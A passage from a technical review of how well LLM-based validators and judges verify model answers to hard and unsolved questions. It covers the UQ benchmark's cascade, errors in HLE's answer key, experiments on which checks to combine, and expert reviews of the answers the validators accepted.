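*Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses the opposite problem, in which a judge gives higher ratings to answers from its own model family partly because they are better. A clearer test would compare how often different judges accept the same wrong answers.

Nie and colleagues then used each of six validators to rank the five answering models by how many of their answers it accepted. The order changed erratically from one validator to the next, with Gemini, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each coming first at least once. Only o3's cascade, the strongest of the six validators, reproduced the true order.

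Weak validators do so badly because their acceptance rates depend very little on how often a model is right. A validator with recall r and false-accept rate f accepts a share f + (r − f)b of the answers from a model with base rate b. If r and f are the same for every model, the better model should always have the higher acceptance rate. But for Claude's plain prompt, r − f is only 2 percentage points, so a model that is right 10 points more often gains 0.2 points in acceptance. Chance or a slight preference for the other model's answers can easily reverse that. For o3's cascade, r − f is 23 points, and the same lead adds 2.3 points. Even this is small if each model has only 100 answers, since an acceptance rate of 14% then has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

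*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found similar instability when it used automated judges to rank seven methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. With poor judges, defined as those with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) below 0.3, the best method often ranked fourth to sixth. The two-model cascade, the most precise of the UQ validators, has an F1 score of about 0.30.

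Based on the rankings, Nie and colleagues advise against building leaderboards from such validators alone and leave the final comparison of models to human reviewers.

### A check on 30 Stack Exchange questions

HLE is only a substitute for unsolved questions. Its questions have short answers that an expert already knows, while many UQ questions ask for a new proof. Nie and colleagues therefore collected 30 Stack Exchange questions that met their other selection criteria but already had a trusted answer, such as one accepted on the site. The same models and prompts produced a similar pattern of accuracy on this set, which the researchers describe as meaningful transfer.

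The evidence is weak, partly because 30 answers are too few to distinguish a mediocre validator from a good one. If a validator were right on 24 of them, the 95% interval would run from 63% to 90%. The comparison also relies on accuracy, which is again a poor guide. The team had used these 30 questions to help design the validators, so they aren't an entirely fresh test, even though the team didn't tune the prompts again between the two sets.

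Like the questions in HLE, the 30 questions have already been solved. Some of their answers were public, so a judge may have seen them in training.

### Errors in the answer key

All these scores depend on HLE's answer key, which contains many errors. The research company FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its answer fully. The exam's makers later ran their own check and put the rate at 18%. Scale AI, one of the organizations behind HLE, also offered rewards to people who reported serious errors.

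The way the makers selected questions probably made this worse. If the key was wrong, a model's correct answer counted as a failure, so the question stayed in the exam.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions with experts and models. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation accompanying the answer. The changes in model scores imply that the question or answer itself was revised for about a quarter of the text questions. On those, seven models scored 8 to 20% before revision and 43 to 52% after. Flawed answers were usually wrong rather than incomplete or ambiguous.

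Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged 16 of the answers in the key to be wrong or physically impossible. In one case from Zhai and colleagues, the question was how often a technique for speeding up language models accepts a draft when the drafting model and the checking model are identical. The answer in the key was "less than always" because of tiny numerical differences between computations, but in theory the technique always accepts the draft.

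The UQ validators weren't given the answer key, so errors in the key could affect only the scoring. Suppose the key is wrong for 100 of the 500 questions and the models answered 20 of these correctly. Scoring against the key would mark all 20 wrong. If the two-model cascade accepted these at the same rate as other correct answers, about 5 of its 24 "wrong" acceptances would really be right. Its true precision would then be 21 out of 40, just over half, instead of 40%. Some of the 16 "correct" answers may also match a wrong key, which would lower the figure. The key's error rate on this sample is uncertain, partly because the sample leaves out multiple-choice questions.

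The key also covers only final answers, while UQ's correctness check considers the reasoning too. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, 24 of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer contained a reasoning error. A judge that rejected those 24 would have lower recall against the key, even though the errors were real. However, most of them were side remarks or slips that didn't affect the result, and only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

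### Newer models and cleaner questions

The judges in the UQ test are more than a year old, and some newer ones do better. When judges in Yeadon and colleagues' study worked without the answer key, Anthropic's Fable 5 accepted 96% of the sound solutions and 27% of the faulty ones. Its likelihood ratio from a single reading was about 3.5, slightly above the 3.0 of o3's full cascade, and its recall was far higher. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same ratio, but most of the other judges were much weaker, at 1.1 to 1.5. The comparison with the UQ test is rough because the questions and answering models were different. If 13% of the answers were correct, a ratio of 3.5 would still give a precision of only 34%.

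Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tested another elaborate validator on questions that Zhai and colleagues had kept unchanged. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of small steps. Each step must rest on a citation, a computation or a fact given in the question, and separate judges check that this support accounts for every change. If a judge objects, the system can repair the solution and try again. The system accepted 105 of 185 answers, and 96 of the accepted answers matched the key, a precision of 91%.

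This is far higher than UQ's 40% because the answers were better to begin with. The model that produced them could search the web and was right 84% of the time before any check. The validator's approval raised the odds that an answer was correct from about 5:1 to about 11:1, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2. At UQ's base rate of 13%, the same ratio would give a precision of 24%. However, the errors may have been unusually hard to detect, since a strong model had made them even with web search.

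A much simpler method did about as well. Saldivar and Slivinski told a single judge, Claude Opus, to accept an answer only if it was highly confident. Of the 148 answers it accepted, 134 (90.5%) were right. The two approaches made different mistakes. When they accepted only answers that passed the step-by-step system and were also among the 105 that a Claude Opus judge was most confident in, 74 of 77 were right.

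Saldivar and Slivinski also reexamined the 9 accepted answers that disagreed with the key. A panel of four AI systems consistently sided with the validator on two, with the key on one, and reached no stable verdict on the other six. They take this as a sign that the true precision is above 91%, and also report a "favorable" precision of 100%, which counts every defensible disagreement with the key as correct. The panel is weak support for that figure because its models may share the mistakes of the models that wrote and accepted the answers.

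## Experiments on which checks to combine

In the UQ test, the two stages before the correctness check barely raised the likelihood ratio, but running the cascade on a second model helped somewhat more. Experiments that add or remove checks show more directly which checks are worth adding.

### Checks that make different errors

Some checks add almost nothing to others. *RouteAudit* (2026) compared sets of up to three verifiers in four settings, and in each setting one verifier alone did as well as the full set. The correlation between any two verifiers' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.88. All the verifiers inspected the same outputs, and two of them ran on the same model.

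Two checks built separately can still make the same errors. In *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), two programs, written in different languages and with different data structures, each calculated a satellite catalog's seven published counts. They agreed on all seven, but three were wrong, one more than four times too high, because both programs misread the source's status codes in the same way. Two judges that misread a question in the same way could also agree on a wrong answer.

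Saldivar and Slivinski had more encouraging results. They planted one error in each of 95 proofs and had GPT-5.5 look for it in two ways, by reading the whole proof and by checking each step against a stated justification.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught in the whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
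| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

The step-by-step check caught 12 errors that the whole-proof check missed, and the whole-proof check caught one that the step-by-step check missed. Almost all of the difference came from hidden premises, which are easy to miss in flowing prose but stand out when every step must list what it uses. Adding the step-by-step check to the whole-proof check would therefore help a lot, but the reverse would help very little.

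Saldivar and Slivinski also combined their step-by-step system with two whole-answer judges, Claude Opus and an OpenAI model, on the 185 exam answers described earlier. Of the original answers, 155 were correct. The likelihood ratios below, calculated from the published counts, are approximate because the step-by-step system could revise an answer before accepting it.

| Rule | Accepted | Correct | Likelihood ratio |
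|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three accepts | 140 | 125 | 1.6 |
| At least two accept | 109 | 102 | 2.8 |
| All three accept | 67 | 65 | 6.3 |

Each method alone had a ratio between 2.1 and 2.7. Requiring all three gave a ratio of 6.3, roughly half the ratio of about 13 expected if their errors had been independent. The 6.3 is very uncertain because only two wrong answers passed all three methods.

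### Removing checks from a working system

To measure what each check contributes, one can remove it and see how much worse the system gets. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriVAL*, did this for optimization problems, such as planning delivery routes at the lowest cost. Their system first lists the facts in a written description, then turns them into a mathematical formulation, and finally writes code for solver software. After each stage, a language model validates the result:

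- The semantic validator compares the list of facts with the original description.
- The formulation validator checks the variables, the constraints and the quantity to minimize or maximize.
- The code validator checks whether the program matches the formulation.

The table shows the share of problems solved on two benchmarks, IndustryOR (99 problems) and the harder NL4COP (150 problems). The ranges cover five runs.

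| Version | IndustryOR | NL4COP |
|---|---|---|
| All three validators (best run) | 89.9% | 87.3% |
| No semantic validator | 85.9–88.9% | 82.0–86.0% |
| No formulation validator | 81.8–85.9% | 73.3–76.0% |
| No code validator | 83.8–87.9% | 78.7–84.0% |
| No validators | 76.8–78.8% | 66.0–69.3% |

Fang and colleagues report that removing all three validators lowered scores by 11.1 to 13.1 percentage points on IndustryOR and 18.0 to 21.3 on NL4COP. The smaller figures are fairer because they compare best runs with best runs. In that comparison, the formulation validator mattered most (4.0 points on IndustryOR and 11.3 on NL4COP), while the semantic validator accounted for only one or two problems on each benchmark.

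The validators also overlapped. On IndustryOR, the losses from removing each of the three validators separately add up to 7 points, but removing all three at once lowered the score by 11. When one validator was missing, the others apparently caught some of the errors it would have caught.

These gains come from repairs. When a validator finds a fault, TriVAL revises its work and tries again, up to five times per stage, then moves on with the result it has, even if the validator still finds a fault. UQ's cascade can filter out wrong answers but doesn't correct them, so the TriVAL percentages don't predict how a similar set of checks would affect precision.

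A second experiment lets us roughly separate the two effects. Fang and colleagues added the formulation and code validators to OR-LLM-Agent, an existing system that lacked them. The share of problems solved rose by 5.4 percentage points on IndustryOR (from 77.8% to 83.2%) and by 18.2 points on NL4COP (from 52.0% to 70.2%). On IndustryOR, the formulation validator flagged 37 of the 99 problems, although the original system got only about 22 wrong. At least 15 of the flagged problems were therefore ones the system would probably have solved anyway. Rejecting every flagged answer outright would have discarded about a fifth of the correct answers. If a flag instead prompts a revision, a false alarm only adds computing time, unless the revision makes a correct answer wrong.

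### Searching for a set of checks

People chose the checks in UQ and TriVAL by judgment. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, instead had a program search for them. The search starts from a set of model answers already labeled correct or wrong:

1. A language model writes several small sets of checks as Python functions. One function might test whether an answer is in the required format, and another whether the explanation agrees with the final result.
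2. A program runs each set on the labeled answers. By default, an answer must pass every check in the set.
3. For the most promising set, a model reviews examples of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections and suggests changes.
4. Another call rewrites the set, and the search returns to step 2. After 20 rounds, it keeps the best set found.

The final sets contained only one to six checks. The table gives results for two of the five models that ran the search, on competition mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench), multi-step use of software tools (ComplexFuncBench) and following precise instructions (IFBench). GPT-4.1 wrote the answers used in the search. The last column shows results for the same checks on answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

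| Benchmark and search model | First set | After search | On the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| AIME, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.6 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| ComplexFuncBench, GPT-5.4 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
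| IFBench, GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| IFBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka call these F1 scores. The numbers are consistent with an average of two F1 scores, one for accepting correct answers and one for rejecting wrong ones. On AIME, where GPT-4.1 was right 36.7% of the time, a validator that rejected everything would score 38.8 on this measure. GPT-5.4's first set scored exactly 38.8, so the search probably started from a useless validator there. The final score of 80.1 is consistent with, for example, a validator that accepts 81% of correct answers and 19% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.

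The scores after the search are probably too high, because they seem to come from the same labeled answers that guided it. The other model's answers are a better test, although the questions are the same. Most of the sets in the table still performed well on them, but the largest gain, from 30.1 to 85.1, disappeared. The score of 49.7 is what a validator would get by rejecting every answer if about 1% of them were correct.

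During the search, checks for the presence of some item became rarer, and checks for consistency and logic became more common. Format checks remained the largest group. They can work well on a benchmark with strict output rules, but a false proof can also be formatted correctly. The search can't run on unsolved questions, because nobody can label the answers. One could run it on solved questions from the same field and hope that the checks carry over to the unsolved ones.

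### Testing a solution by what it helps to solve

Consequence-Based Utility, a method that Son and colleagues developed for research mathematics, brings in information of a different kind. Instead of reading a solution for errors, it measures whether the solution helps a model answer other questions. It works as follows:

1. Find one or more related questions with known answers that the same method should solve.
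2. Give a model the original question and the candidate solution as an example, and have it solve a related question.
3. Repeat this many times (64 in the main experiments). The share of correct results is the candidate's utility.
4. Rank the candidates by utility.

One question in the experiment asks for a number associated with a mathematical structure called D8. A correct solution shows that this number equals the number of "left cells" in the structure, which is 11,504. A wrong solution also reduces the problem to counting left cells, but confuses them with other objects and gets 170. The related question asks for the corresponding number for another structure, E7, where the answer is known. A model that follows the wrong solution will probably count the wrong objects again, and comparing its result with the known answer reveals the mistake.

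Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 questions written by mathematics faculty, each with up to two related questions. Every question had one solution by an expert and nine by models, four correct and five wrong. As an ordinary judge, GPT-OSS-120B had an AUC of 71.4%. When the same model solved related questions instead, AUC rose to 79.6%, and the top-ranked solution was correct 76% of the time, up from 67%. Both approaches had 64 attempts, so the gain didn't come from extra computing.

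Under the bell-curve assumption used for other AUC figures, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.6. At a 10% base rate, this would raise precision from about 17% to 22%.

The utility method seems to correct some known weaknesses of judges. The GPT-OSS-120B judge rated the expert's solution, which is often short, above the average wrong one only 49% of the time, compared with 83% for the utility score. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge scored above average and the utility method scored below average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument. A polished summary can score well with a judge even if it gives a model little help with the next problem.

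The utility score and the judge's score also predict correctness better together than separately. Son and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from these scores whether a solution was correct. With Qwen3-235B, its accuracy was 66.7% using the judge's score alone, 72.7% using the utility score alone, and 79.7% using both.

The main obstacle is obtaining related questions. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each package of a main question, its variants and their solutions. As a cheaper alternative, they had models write related questions from earlier papers or from the original question, and kept only those on which three models agreed about the answer. In tests of these two methods, AUC for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 51% to 62% and from 49% to 70%. These results are weaker evidence because a model also labeled the candidate solutions as correct or wrong.

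The related questions must also have the right difficulty, because the example makes no difference if the model can already solve them or if they are too hard even with a good example. On a set of easier contest problems, the ordinary judge did better, with an AUC of 69% against 64%. For some unsolved questions, there may be no related solved question that needs the same new idea. A solution with a sound method and one fatal error could also help the model solve the related questions and so score well.

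### Graded scores instead of a yes or no

A cascade has no adjustable threshold. Its users can require more yes verdicts, but they can't set it to accept, say, the best 5% of answers, as they could with a graded score.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains such a score without any training. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 20 assigns a probability to each rating before it writes one down. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely rating, but this method multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results. For example, a judge that gives 60% probability to a rating of 18 and 40% to a rating of 13 produces a score of 16.

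One experiment compared scoring methods on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, where one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed. In one pair, the failed attempt had never confirmed that a faster database query gave the same results as the original. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale detected this omission but gave both attempts the same rating in 88 of 100 trials. Probability-weighted scores on a 20-point scale produced no ties, and the successful attempt scored higher in 77 of 100 trials.

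Over many pairs, the finer scale raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 repeated scores raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Most of that gain came from the first few repeats, because averaging removes random variation but not the judge's consistent mistakes. Combining three criteria (the task's requirements, the format of the output, and signs of failure in the logs) raised accuracy to 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone.

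When Kwok and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of five attempts on each task, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so using the scores achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On a software repair benchmark with three attempts per task, it achieved about a quarter.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that a scoring method that works well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers was right 86 to 93% of the time, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method was right about 43% of the time, less than a single judge call (46 to 49%).

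The scores can be calculated and used to rank answers without labels, but finding out how many wrong answers pass a given threshold requires grading a sample, which must be large if the target is strict. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of wrong answers pass, graders need a sample with about 300 wrong answers, and the validator must reject all of them. The graded answers should also resemble those the validator will face, which is hard to ensure for unsolved questions.

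### Sending the uncertain cases to an expert

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, set the thresholds while the validator is in use. Their system, OMVV, has several cheap verifiers and an oracle, an expensive source of correct verdicts. It handles each answer as follows:

1. It picks one of the cheap verifiers at random, favoring those with a better record of accuracy and cost.
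2. It combines the verifier's score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with this one.
3. It accepts the answer if the combined score is above an upper threshold and rejects it if the score is below a lower one. In between, it asks the oracle.
4. It also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the oracle, so that it can discover mistakes there.
5. It uses the oracle's verdicts to adjust the thresholds and the preferences among verifiers.

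Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, the false-accept rate stays below a chosen target plus a margin that shrinks as feedback accumulates. The share of correct answers wrongly rejected has a similar bound. The proof doesn't assume that questions stay equally hard, which helps when users keep bringing new ones.

In the experiments, both targets were 20%. The low-compute verifiers were two small Qwen models. The table shows the false-accept rates of OMVV and of each verifier used alone with adjustable thresholds.

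| Question set | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | OMVV | Answers OMVV sent to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Logic puzzles | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| Trivia | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| Algebra | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 14.9% |

OMVV met both targets on every set, but much of the improvement may have come from agreement among answers rather than from routing. The small verifiers gave wrong mathematical answers an average score of about 0.83 out of 1, so their scores alone were of little use. Agreement is easy to calculate for a number or a name but not for a long proof, and it is misleading when a model keeps repeating the same mistake.

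At a 10% base rate, a validator that barely met both targets would have a precision of only 31%. A stricter target would raise precision, but the system would probably have to consult the oracle more often.

For unsolved questions, the oracle would have to be a human expert. At the rates in the table, 500 answers would require about 75 to 125 expert verdicts. In the experiments, the oracle was a computer program or GPT-4o, which can give a verdict within seconds.

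### Retrying until a validator accepts

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking the same answer again from drawing new answers until one passes. Repeated checks can make an acceptance more reliable, but new attempts give wrong answers more chances to pass, as the retry formula showed.

Experiments confirm that a system can fail to pick out the correct answer to many problems even when the model has produced it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used up to 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B at each of 128 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

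The false-accept rate also depends on which model writes the answers. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed a standard set of tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues that accepted programs from weaker models are more often wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that, for a given false-accept rate, the less often a model is right, the larger the share of its accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the weak model is right 15% of the time and the strong one 90%. With the false-accept rates above, about 8% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% for the strong model, because the strong model makes far fewer errors, even though a larger share of them pass. The strong model may lose this advantage on questions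 that are hard for both.

If a check gives a graded score, adjusting the passing threshold for each model can partly correct for stronger models' wrong answers passing more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used 19 scoring models to score wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of the 19 scoring models. When the threshold was reset for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9, about the number expected by chance. Resetting the threshold requires labeled answers from each new model.

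How strict a validator should be depends on how many attempts the model gets. In a test on software repairs, a model's first attempt solved 32.5% of the problems. Accepting only repairs that a validator scored above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because some of the rejected repairs were correct and the model had no second try. With four or more attempts, a stricter threshold worked better. These figures count a missing repair as no worse than a faulty one, so they would understate the value of rejection if faulty repairs did real damage.

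Extra judgments can also help more as the number of attempts grows. On GPQA, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the success rate by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, where many wrong answers passed most of the judge calls, using nine calls instead of one made almost no difference at any number of attempts.

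## What experts found when they read the accepted answers

Nie and colleagues had eight models answer all 500 UQ questions and ran the 4,000 answers through the cascade, with o3 as the judge and three verdicts per stage. They then asked subject experts and the people who posted the questions to read answers that passed.

### Pass rates and human verdicts

| Answering model | Passed, of 500 | Pass rate | Checked by people | Judged correct |
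|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Pro | 75 | 15.0% | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 8.8% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 5.0% | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 5.0% | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 | 2.2% | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 1.4% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 1.2% | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |
| All answers (sum) | 193 | 4.8% | 106 | 11 |
| Different questions | 144 | 28.8% | 91 | 10 |

The last row is lower than the sum because some questions had accepted answers from more than one model. Six of the ten solved questions are in mathematics, and the others are in physics, statistics, programming and the history of computing.

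The pass rate is a poor guide to which model is best. More of o3's answers passed than Gemini's, but reviewers approved only 1 of the 25 o3 answers they checked, compared with 3 of 10 from Gemini. Across all the OpenAI models, 7 of 85 checked answers (8%) were correct, compared with 4 of 21 (19%) for the other companies' models. One possible explanation is that o3 tends to fail to detect mistakes that OpenAI's models share, but the samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

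The UQ team also picked 25 questions with an especially high number of views and votes. Four answers to these questions passed the cascade. People checked three of them and found all three wrong.

### Where the other answers failed

Weaker models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed early in the cascade more often than stronger ones. Very few answers from o3 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the first stage, which tests relevance. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often failed the fact/logic check, which Nie and colleagues interpret as a sign that the two models' answers were fluent but unreliable. This interpretation assumes o3 was right about the errors it reported.

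The team also concludes that every stage adds meaningful filtering, because the failures are spread across all three. This doesn't follow, because a stage that rejected a third of the answers at random would also produce failures. To know whether a stage helps, we would need to know how many of the answers it rejected were correct.

### How far to trust the 11%

Ten correct out of 91 is a precision of 11%. The 91 were not a random sample, so the 95% confidence interval of 6% to 19%, which assumes one, is only a rough guide. Nie and colleagues warn that the checked cases lean toward wrong answers, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. A reviewer can reject a proof after finding one false step but has to follow all of it to approve it.

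Reviewers had not reached a verdict on the other 53 questions. Precision would be 7% (10 out of 144) if all 53 answers were wrong, and 44% if all were right. If reviewers were twice as likely to reach a verdict on a wrong answer as on a correct one, about 28 of the 144 would be correct, a precision of 20%.

### The comparison on 25 questions

In a separate test, reviewers judged four models' answers to 25 of the questions, including answers that the cascade had rejected. Twenty of the questions were in mathematics. The cascade and the reviewers both rejected every answer from o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The cascade accepted three answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reviewers approved one of those three.

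The two sides therefore agreed on 23 of Gemini's 25 answers, or 92%. This sounds impressive, but a validator that rejected everything would have agreed with the reviewers on 24. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The cascade accepted 12% of the answers and the reviewers 4%, so the agreement expected by chance is

0.12 × 0.04 + 0.88 × 0.96 = 0.85

and kappa is (0.92 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or 0.468 before rounding. Nie and colleagues describe this as "moderate" agreement, following a common convention. The whole figure depends on one answer. If the reviewers had rejected that one too, agreement would still have been 88%, but kappa would have been zero.

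Reviewers also assessed the judge's reasoning and found it sound for 19 of Gemini's 25 answers. They agreed with 23 of the verdicts, so in at least four cases they accepted the verdict but not the reasoning behind it.

### Accepted answers that reviewers rejected

Some of the wrong answers should not have passed under the cascade's own rules. One user asked whether a common search method, choosing variables at random, always quickly solves logical formulas that are known to have a solution. o3's answer begins "Nobody knows" and explains why a proof in either direction is difficult. A reviewer rejected it because it doesn't say whether the user's conjecture is true.

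In another case, the user wanted a fast way to find the signs of a network's eigenvalues when their absolute values are already known. The reviewer called o4-mini's reply "a long winded way of saying 'I don't know.'"

Both answers still received three yes verdicts on correctness, although the prompt rules out an answer that "just states that this is an open problem". The word "just" may have allowed them to pass, since both give several paragraphs of reasons. In the first case, o3 was also judging its own answer.

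Invented references were a common problem among the accepted answers. A MathOverflow user asked which structure in category theory corresponds to a technique from the theory of computation. o3 Pro named one and cited a list of supporting papers, including one by J. van Oosten and A. Pitts in a 1994 volume of a real journal. The reviewer looked up the volume and found no such paper. The reviewer gave no other reason for rejecting the answer, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the mathematical claim is right. Wrong answers are easier to grade because a reviewer can reject one after a few minutes spent checking a reference, without the specialist knowledge needed to assess the claim itself.

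The remaining published example is harder to classify. A user half remembered a story from the 1970s in which a man wakes from suspended animation, finds that society has collapsed and rescues a frightened child. According to o3 Pro, this was Wilson Tucker's 1970 novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun*. The answer matched each remembered detail to the plot and added that the book has about 150 to 180 pages and often appears in anthologies. A Stack Exchange user objected that the editions have between 192 and 252 pages and that the only collection to include the novel dates from 1997, and asked how far one could trust the rest of the answer.

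The UQ reviewer marked the answer as incorrect. Yet the person who had asked the question thought o3 Pro had probably named the right book, and later accepted a human answer that named the same book and cited the model's answer. The answer solved the problem for someone who wants a title, but it fails the correctness prompt, which requires both the process and the conclusion to be right. The strict standard is reasonable here because a model can present a user's memories as the plot of almost any book, and the close match then makes the answer look well supported.

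### Accepted answers that reviewers approved

The "correct" verdicts also need checking. Nie and colleagues published four of the answers that received them and labeled two borderline. One of those two evaluates an integral by a method the user had already outlined, although the user had asked for a more standard one.

The other borderline answer, from o3 Pro, is to a question about a chain of sets of numbers that starts with the fractions. Each new set contains all real solutions of equations whose coefficients and exponents come from the previous set. The user asked whether the chain keeps growing forever, and the answer was again that nobody knows what happens beyond the second step. The user considered this "on the mark" but noted that much of it had already appeared in comments on the question. The UQ team counted this answer as correct but counted two others of the same kind as wrong.

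This answer also falsely claims that nobody has found a countable number system (one whose members could be listed one by one) that the step leaves unchanged. Such a system is easy to build by repeating the step forever, adding all sums, products and quotients each time, and collecting all the resulting numbers. Any equation over this collection uses only finitely many numbers, which must all have appeared by some stage, so the next stage contains its solutions. This construction doesn't answer the user's question, but the fact/logic check should catch this kind of error.

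DeepSeek R1's answer to a statistics question has a more serious fault. The question concerns the QR decomposition of a random matrix whose rows have different scales. This procedure turns the matrix's columns into perpendicular columns of length 1. The first column keeps its direction, and the second keeps only the part that is perpendicular to the first. DeepSeek R1 gave a formula for how likely each result is. The user thought the formula looked correct on first inspection, and a doctoral student on the UQ team also judged it correct.

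DeepSeek R1's formula is right for one column but wrong for two or more. Suppose the first row has a scale 1,000 times larger than the others. Both columns of the random matrix then usually point almost exactly along the first axis. After the procedure, the first column still does, but the second is nearly perpendicular to that axis. The formula doesn't change when the two columns are swapped, so it wrongly treats both orders as equally likely.

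In the fourth answer, o4-mini explains how to calculate the temperature of a planet orbiting a black hole and heated by cosmic background radiation. The user was happy to accept it, although it is mostly a list of steps. It is also inconsistent. One formula multiplies the background temperature by the gravitational time-dilation factor, which would give about 160,000 kelvin for a factor of 60,000. A later passage uses the fourth root of that factor and gets 42 kelvin, a figure taken from the question.

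Removing the statistics answer and the "open problem" answer would lower precision from 11% to 9%. Counting the book title as correct would instead raise it to 12%. The choice of standard therefore changes precision only slightly, although it determines whether several individual answers count as correct.

### Do these results match the exam results?

On exam questions, o3's cascade had a likelihood ratio of about 3. The expert verdicts on UQ put the odds that an accepted answer was correct at 10 to 81. If the same ratio applied there, the odds before the cascade would be 10 to 243, a base rate of about 4% correct answers. That is plausible for questions chosen because models seemed unable to answer them, but it is very uncertain. With precision anywhere between 7% and 44%, the implied base rate ranges from about 2% to 20%.

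The ratio may not have carried over to UQ, because at least one of the rates used to calculate it did not. On the exam, the cascade accepted about 11% of wrong answers. At that rate, it would have accepted about 57 of each model's 500 answers even if every one was wrong. Only o3 Pro had that many accepted, and GPT-4o had none. With the same prompts, the cascade was evidently much stricter on UQ, perhaps because a long argument gives the judge more to object to than a short exam answer. Recall may also have fallen, by more or less than the rate of accepting wrong answers.

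### The 700 Erdős problems

Feng and colleagues' study of 700 Erdős problems from a public database is a second source of expert verdicts on screened answers. Their system, Aletheia, has a verifier that works in ordinary language rather than Lean. Of the 212 answers the verifier passed, 12 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. The other 200 divide as follows.

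| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Here the choice of standard matters far more than it did for UQ, because it changes precision almost fivefold.

Most of the 50 answers in the middle row solved a problem that was misprinted, incomplete or open to more than one reading. The prompts hadn't included the database's conventions, so Aletheia often gave a technical term a valid but unintended meaning. In one case, the solution was correct and not trivial, and the problem's wording matched Erdős's own paper, but outside experts found that wording flawed. A relevance check like UQ's would probably pass such an answer, because it fits the question as written.

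Of the 13 good answers, five pointed to published solutions, three rediscovered published solutions, and five appeared to be new, although three of those five solved only part of a problem. The team had counted as many as nine apparently new solutions before it finished searching the literature, and Liu later put the number at four. The search took the experts more effort than checking the proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

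Feng and colleagues also treated faulty references more leniently than the UQ reviewer did. Aletheia's solution to problem 652 cites a theorem from a 1992 paper that the team could not find. A later paper by the same mathematicians contains a similar theorem with different exponents. The argument still worked after the team corrected the numbers, so they counted the solution as a success, though a reviewer who rejected any answer with a nonexistent reference would not have.

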